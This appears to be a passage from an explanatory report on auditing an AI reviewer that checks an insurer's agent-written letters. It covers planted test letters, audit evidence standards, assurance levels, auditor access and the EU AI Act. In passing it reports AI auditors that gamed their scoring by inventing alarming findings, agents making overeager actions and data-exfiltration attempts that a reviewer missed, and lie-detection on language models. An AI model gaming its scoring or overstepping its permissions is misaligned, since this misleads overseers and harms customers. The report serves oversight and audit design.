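The calculation assumes that the letters are separate, varied examples. Three hundred copies of one letter would mostly test whether the reviewer can catch that letter. The labels must also be right. METR estimates that about 6% of the transcripts it presumed harmless but didn't check are mislabeled. If six of the insurer's 300 planted letters were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would release those six and appear to have a miss rate of 2%. A second person should confirm that each letter breaks the rule.

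The test also needs good letters. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to find behaviours planted in other models. Under the first two scoring methods, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. To keep false alarms low, the researchers had to change the scoring and include models with nothing planted. If the insurer adjusted its reviewer until it caught every planted letter but never tested it on good ones, it could end up with a reviewer that stops far too many good letters.

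The 1% limit applies only to the kinds of violation that were planted. If all 300 planted letters stated the wrong excess, the reviewer could catch every one with ordinary code that compares two numbers. The same reviewer might release every letter that wrongly promises cover for a slow leak, and the test result would be the same.

A reviewer's miss rate can vary a lot with the kind of violation. In Anthropic's own tests of auto mode, the reviewer missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send out data and 17% of the real overeager actions. If Anthropic had tested only the synthetic attempts, it would have had no reason to expect a miss rate three times as high on the real overeager actions.

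The insurer can divide the planted letters among its four rules, but even a perfect score on the 75 letters for each rule supports only an upper limit of about 4% on the reviewer's miss rate for that rule. The letters for each rule also have to include different kinds of mistakes. For the rule on cover, staff could plant promises that ignore an exclusion, exceed the policy limit or rely on an expired policy.

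Staff can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. When the insurer starts selling a policy for solar panels, the working agent may misread a clause that didn't exist when staff wrote the test. To find such mistakes, people still have to read a random sample of released letters and follow up on complaints. They can then add each new kind of mistake to the next set of planted letters.

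## What an outside assessor can test

The insurer's own staff can plant letters, match hashes and re-run verdicts whenever they like. An outside party can do only as much of this as its access allows.

A customer has only one letter, which she can compare with her policy. If the insurer signs its emails, she can also check the signature. She may know something the insurer doesn't, such as how long the pipe had been dripping, which helps her spot a wrong verdict on her own claim. But she can't work out the reviewer's miss rate from one letter, and without a signature, she can't tell from a correct letter whether a reviewer read it.

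An auditor can read the decision records, interview staff and choose which verdicts to re-run. However, the insurer normally hires the auditor, and their contract sets out what the auditor may examine.

A regulator with legal powers can demand records that an auditor can only ask for. Depending on the law, it may also be able to get delivery records from the email provider or inspect the insurer's offices without notice. But a regulator that supervises hundreds of companies can't re-run verdicts at each one, so it will often have to rely on an auditor's report. It then needs to know what kind of evidence the report contains.

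### Four kinds of audit evidence

Financial auditors have long had to judge whether a company's internal checks work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its standard on internal controls, *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the check independently.

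The table applies them to May, when the reviewer received blank customer files but the working agent happened to copy every figure correctly.

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor does | What the auditor learns about May |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the claims manager how the reviewer checks figures | The manager describes the intended check, unaware that it is broken |
| Observation | Watches the reviewer process a batch of letters | Every letter gets a pass for figures |
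| Inspection | Reads the decision records | The files were blank, if the records include each document's hash or length |
| Reperformance | Compares the figures in 50 letters with the customers' files | The auditor agrees with all 50 verdicts |

Under *AS 2201*, inquiry alone isn't enough to conclude that a control works. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, notes that observation provides evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently while someone is watching. The insurer could also switch back to the stated model for the day of the auditor's visit.

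Reperformance is normally the strongest test, but in May it would have missed the fault because the letters were correct. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns auditors not to infer that a control works just because they found no errors. They have to test the control directly, which here means giving the reviewer a letter with a wrong figure. The alert also says that a manager's signature confirming a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. An entry of "figures: pass" in the insurer's log is equally weak evidence on its own.

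The auditor also has to consider where the evidence came from. *AS 1105* requires auditors to test whether a company's own records are accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep them so. Under the standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source or when the auditor obtains it directly. The email provider should therefore send its count of letters straight to the auditor. If the insurer forwards the file instead, the auditor has to find out whether anyone at the insurer changed it. More evidence of the same poor quality doesn't help, so 10,000 log entries written by the reviewer itself are little better than 100.

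To estimate how often verdicts are wrong, an auditor needs a random sample of letters. Finding ten wrong verdicts among 50 letters that led to complaints wouldn't show that 20% of all verdicts were wrong. If a program can make the comparison, as with matching hashes, the auditor can check every letter.

### Good design and reliable operation

A control is well designed if using it as intended would prevent or detect the errors that matter. It operates effectively if it works that way in practice. *AS 2201* requires auditors to test both design and operation.

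The insurer's 48-hour print setting was a design fault, because blocked letters would have gone out even if everything else had worked. The broken database link in May and the change of model in July were operational failures. An auditor who read only the design documents would have missed both.

To test the design, auditors often do a walkthrough, following one transaction through the company's real systems from start to finish. At the insurer, an auditor who followed a released letter would not see the 48-hour limit take effect, because the letter would go straight to the post room. To see the print service post a blocked letter, the auditor would have to follow one for at least two days.

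Failures of operation are easy to miss because they may be temporary. An auditor who tests the reviewer in one randomly chosen month has a one in 12 chance of picking May. A random sample of 25 decision records from the whole year has about an 89% chance of including at least one from May, and the hash of the customer's file in that record would reveal the fault. *AS 2201* treats tests over a longer period as stronger evidence. It also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

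An audit opinion under *AS 2201* describes a company's controls on one date. If the company replaces a faulty control early enough for the auditor to test the new one, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for that opinion. The insurer could repair its database link in June and receive a favourable opinion for December, even if the reviewer checked no figures in May. The regulator should therefore ask for an opinion on the whole year. It should also ask the auditor to report every exception, because the insurer has promised to check every letter and a control can be effective under *AS 2201* despite occasional lapses.

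Auditors generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one if the company manages its computer systems well. That is reasonable for the code that looks for the paragraph about complaints, but not for a language model, whose verdicts can vary. The auditor should test how the model applies the rule on cover more as they would test a claims handler's work, using many letters from different months.

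### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and accepts less without checking it.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the system; some internal documents; key staff | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
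| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the system's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Faults in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
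| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the lowest level could be achieved immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if major investment began soon.

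The costs are loose estimates for AI developers, and an audit of one letter reviewer should be much cheaper. A $300,000 annual audit would add $2.50 to the cost of each of the insurer's 120,000 letters.

Suppose an auditor spends three weeks sending test letters to the reviewer, reads the rule set and takes the insurer's word for the rest. This resembles a level 1 audit, which might reveal that the reviewer misjudges slow leaks, but the auditor wouldn't know whether the insurer used a different model for real letters. At level 2, auditors confirm that the system they tested is the one in use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in its output.

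Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one part of a company can give a misleading picture of the whole. The auditor might test the reviewer used for home insurance while the motor insurance department uses an older one. A finding can also go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter or sends some requests to another model. They therefore want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those change. An opinion on the insurer's reviewer could list version 12 of the rules and the hash of the model, and expire when the insurer replaces either.

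If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as existing auditing standards allow. For example, if the insurer wouldn't let anyone see its mail server's records, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion about coverage rather than just report it as "not tested".

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies often resist letting auditors look inside their models, partly to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much such access helps. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was.

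In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The insurer could do the same by showing an auditor a "release" decision that the reviewer had given to another letter. Networks that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 out of 1, which is no better than guessing. More queries and larger networks made no difference. Access to the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and access to all its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

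The audited models were small classifiers with five inputs, and the researchers chose false answers that were hard to detect. The auditors also had no copy of the model to run. An auditor with the insurer's model could catch a swapped answer by repeating the review, and an attestation would also reveal the swap.

Another task was to estimate how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and larger auditing networks generally helped much more than internal access, because the outputs already contain the information needed for an average. The insurer's miss rate is also an average over outputs, so an auditor measuring it should ask to test more letters before asking to see the model's weights.

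Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to detect lies by four large language models. Networks with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 on average after training on 100 labelled examples, slightly better than networks trained on 3,000 examples without that access. With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data. An auditor who trained a detector on the insurer's past failures could also miss a new kind of failure.

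Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. The METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

### Auditing procedures and auditing results

An auditor with excellent access may still be contracted to check only whether staff followed the rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI's policy provided for outsiders to stress-test safeguards, but not to audit whether the company followed the policy.

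None of the 12 companies had committed to letting outside assessors write their reports independently and without suppression. The comparison covers written commitments, so actual practice may have been better or worse.

An audit of procedure at the insurer could confirm that all 10,000 letters went through the stated reviewer, that a manager approved the current rules, and that claims handlers dealt with held letters on time. The reviewer could still have released 20 letters that month with false promises about slow leaks. An audit of results would measure those misses, but an auditor who ignored procedure might report a good miss rate for April without noticing that any employee could rewrite the rules in May. The regulator needs both audits, and the report should state which conclusions come from each.

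### What the law requires

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes, follow the system after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use.

Article 19 requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and also requires it to monitor how the system operates. An insurer that built its own system could be both provider and deployer.

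The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI connected with the products in Annex I.

The Act would matter to the insurer only if it did business in the EU. Even then, Annex III's insurance entry covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for people's life and health policies. Letters about water damage and the reviewer that checks them are probably outside it. If the insurer used one agent to price health policies and another to check the prices, the pricing system would be high-risk. The reviewer's verdicts would probably belong in the pricing system's log, because they would help identify risks. The three articles contain no separate rule for reviewing agents,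 and they don't require an operator to lodge hashes with an outsider.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs won't be enough where people and AI share the work, since many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For a held letter, the log would also need to record which claims handler was responsible and what the handler did, along with the reviewer's verdict.

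Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Whether an audit law covers the insurer depends on its scope. California's SB 53 applies to large developers of frontier models, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require audits of frontier AI companies. Laws with that scope apply to the company that built the reviewer's model, but not to an insurer that rents or downloads it. An audit of the developer also wouldn't show whether the insurer had connected the model to the right customer files. To check that, the regulator would have to rely on its ordinary powers over insurers.

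### Who reviews the reviewer?

The regress argument concludes that adding a reviewer can never settle whether an agent's work is reliable:

1. An AI agent can be wrong, so a reviewer must check its output before anyone relies on it.
2. The reviewer is also an AI agent, and its verdict is its output.
3. A second reviewer must therefore check the first reviewer's verdict.
4. The second reviewer is an AI agent too, so it needs a third, and so on without end.

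In its February 2026 market guide, Gartner also calls for "robust metagovernance controls" on the guardian agents themselves, IT Brew reports. These include real-time monitoring of the agents and "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do. Gartner warns that without independent safeguards, guardian agents could introduce new errors, vulnerabilities or compliance problems.

These controls don't stop the regress by themselves. An unalterable log would preserve the reviewer's verdict on a slow leak, but someone would still have to decide whether the verdict was right. If the real-time monitor is another AI agent, it needs a reviewer too.

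Even if the argument is right, extra reviewers can reduce errors without eliminating them. Suppose the insurer's reviewer misses 20 of 200 bad letters. A second reviewer with the same 10% miss rate, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would miss only about two of those 20. But if ten of the 20 concern slow leaks that both models misread, at least those ten will reach customers, even if the insurer adds a third reviewer with the same weakness.

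A better reply is that the last check doesn't have to be an AI agent. It could be fixed code that people can read and test, a signature from hardware, or a person who reads a sample of letters. Step 4 then fails, but people still need a reason to trust the last check, and how good that reason is depends on which of the insurer's claims they are testing.

The reply works well for coverage because the mail server's signature check and the email provider's count are simple enough for people to verify without another AI agent's judgment.

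The last check on execution is the hardware's signature on an attestation, which an ordinary program can verify. The regulator still depends on the hardware maker, and adding more AI reviewers wouldn't change that.

Performance is harder to test because someone has to decide which facts the test should change. Fixed code can then run the daily test with the four versions of the kitchen-floor letter and compare the results with answers that a person has already confirmed.

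The reply is weakest for accuracy, because applying the rule on cover can require judgement. The final check on that rule is a person reading a sample of letters, who can also make mistakes. Two claims handlers could judge the same letters separately, without seeing the reviewer's verdicts, and a third could settle their disagreements. This would give an estimate of the reviewer's miss rate, with a margin of error.

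Human auditors face a similar regress. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a comparable body for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. But outsiders may question the inspections too. In September 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* called the latest results for the largest accounting firms astonishing. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits in which inspectors found that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. A fall in that share could mean that the audits had improved or that the inspections had become less demanding. An independent party would have to reinspect a sample of the same audits to find out which.
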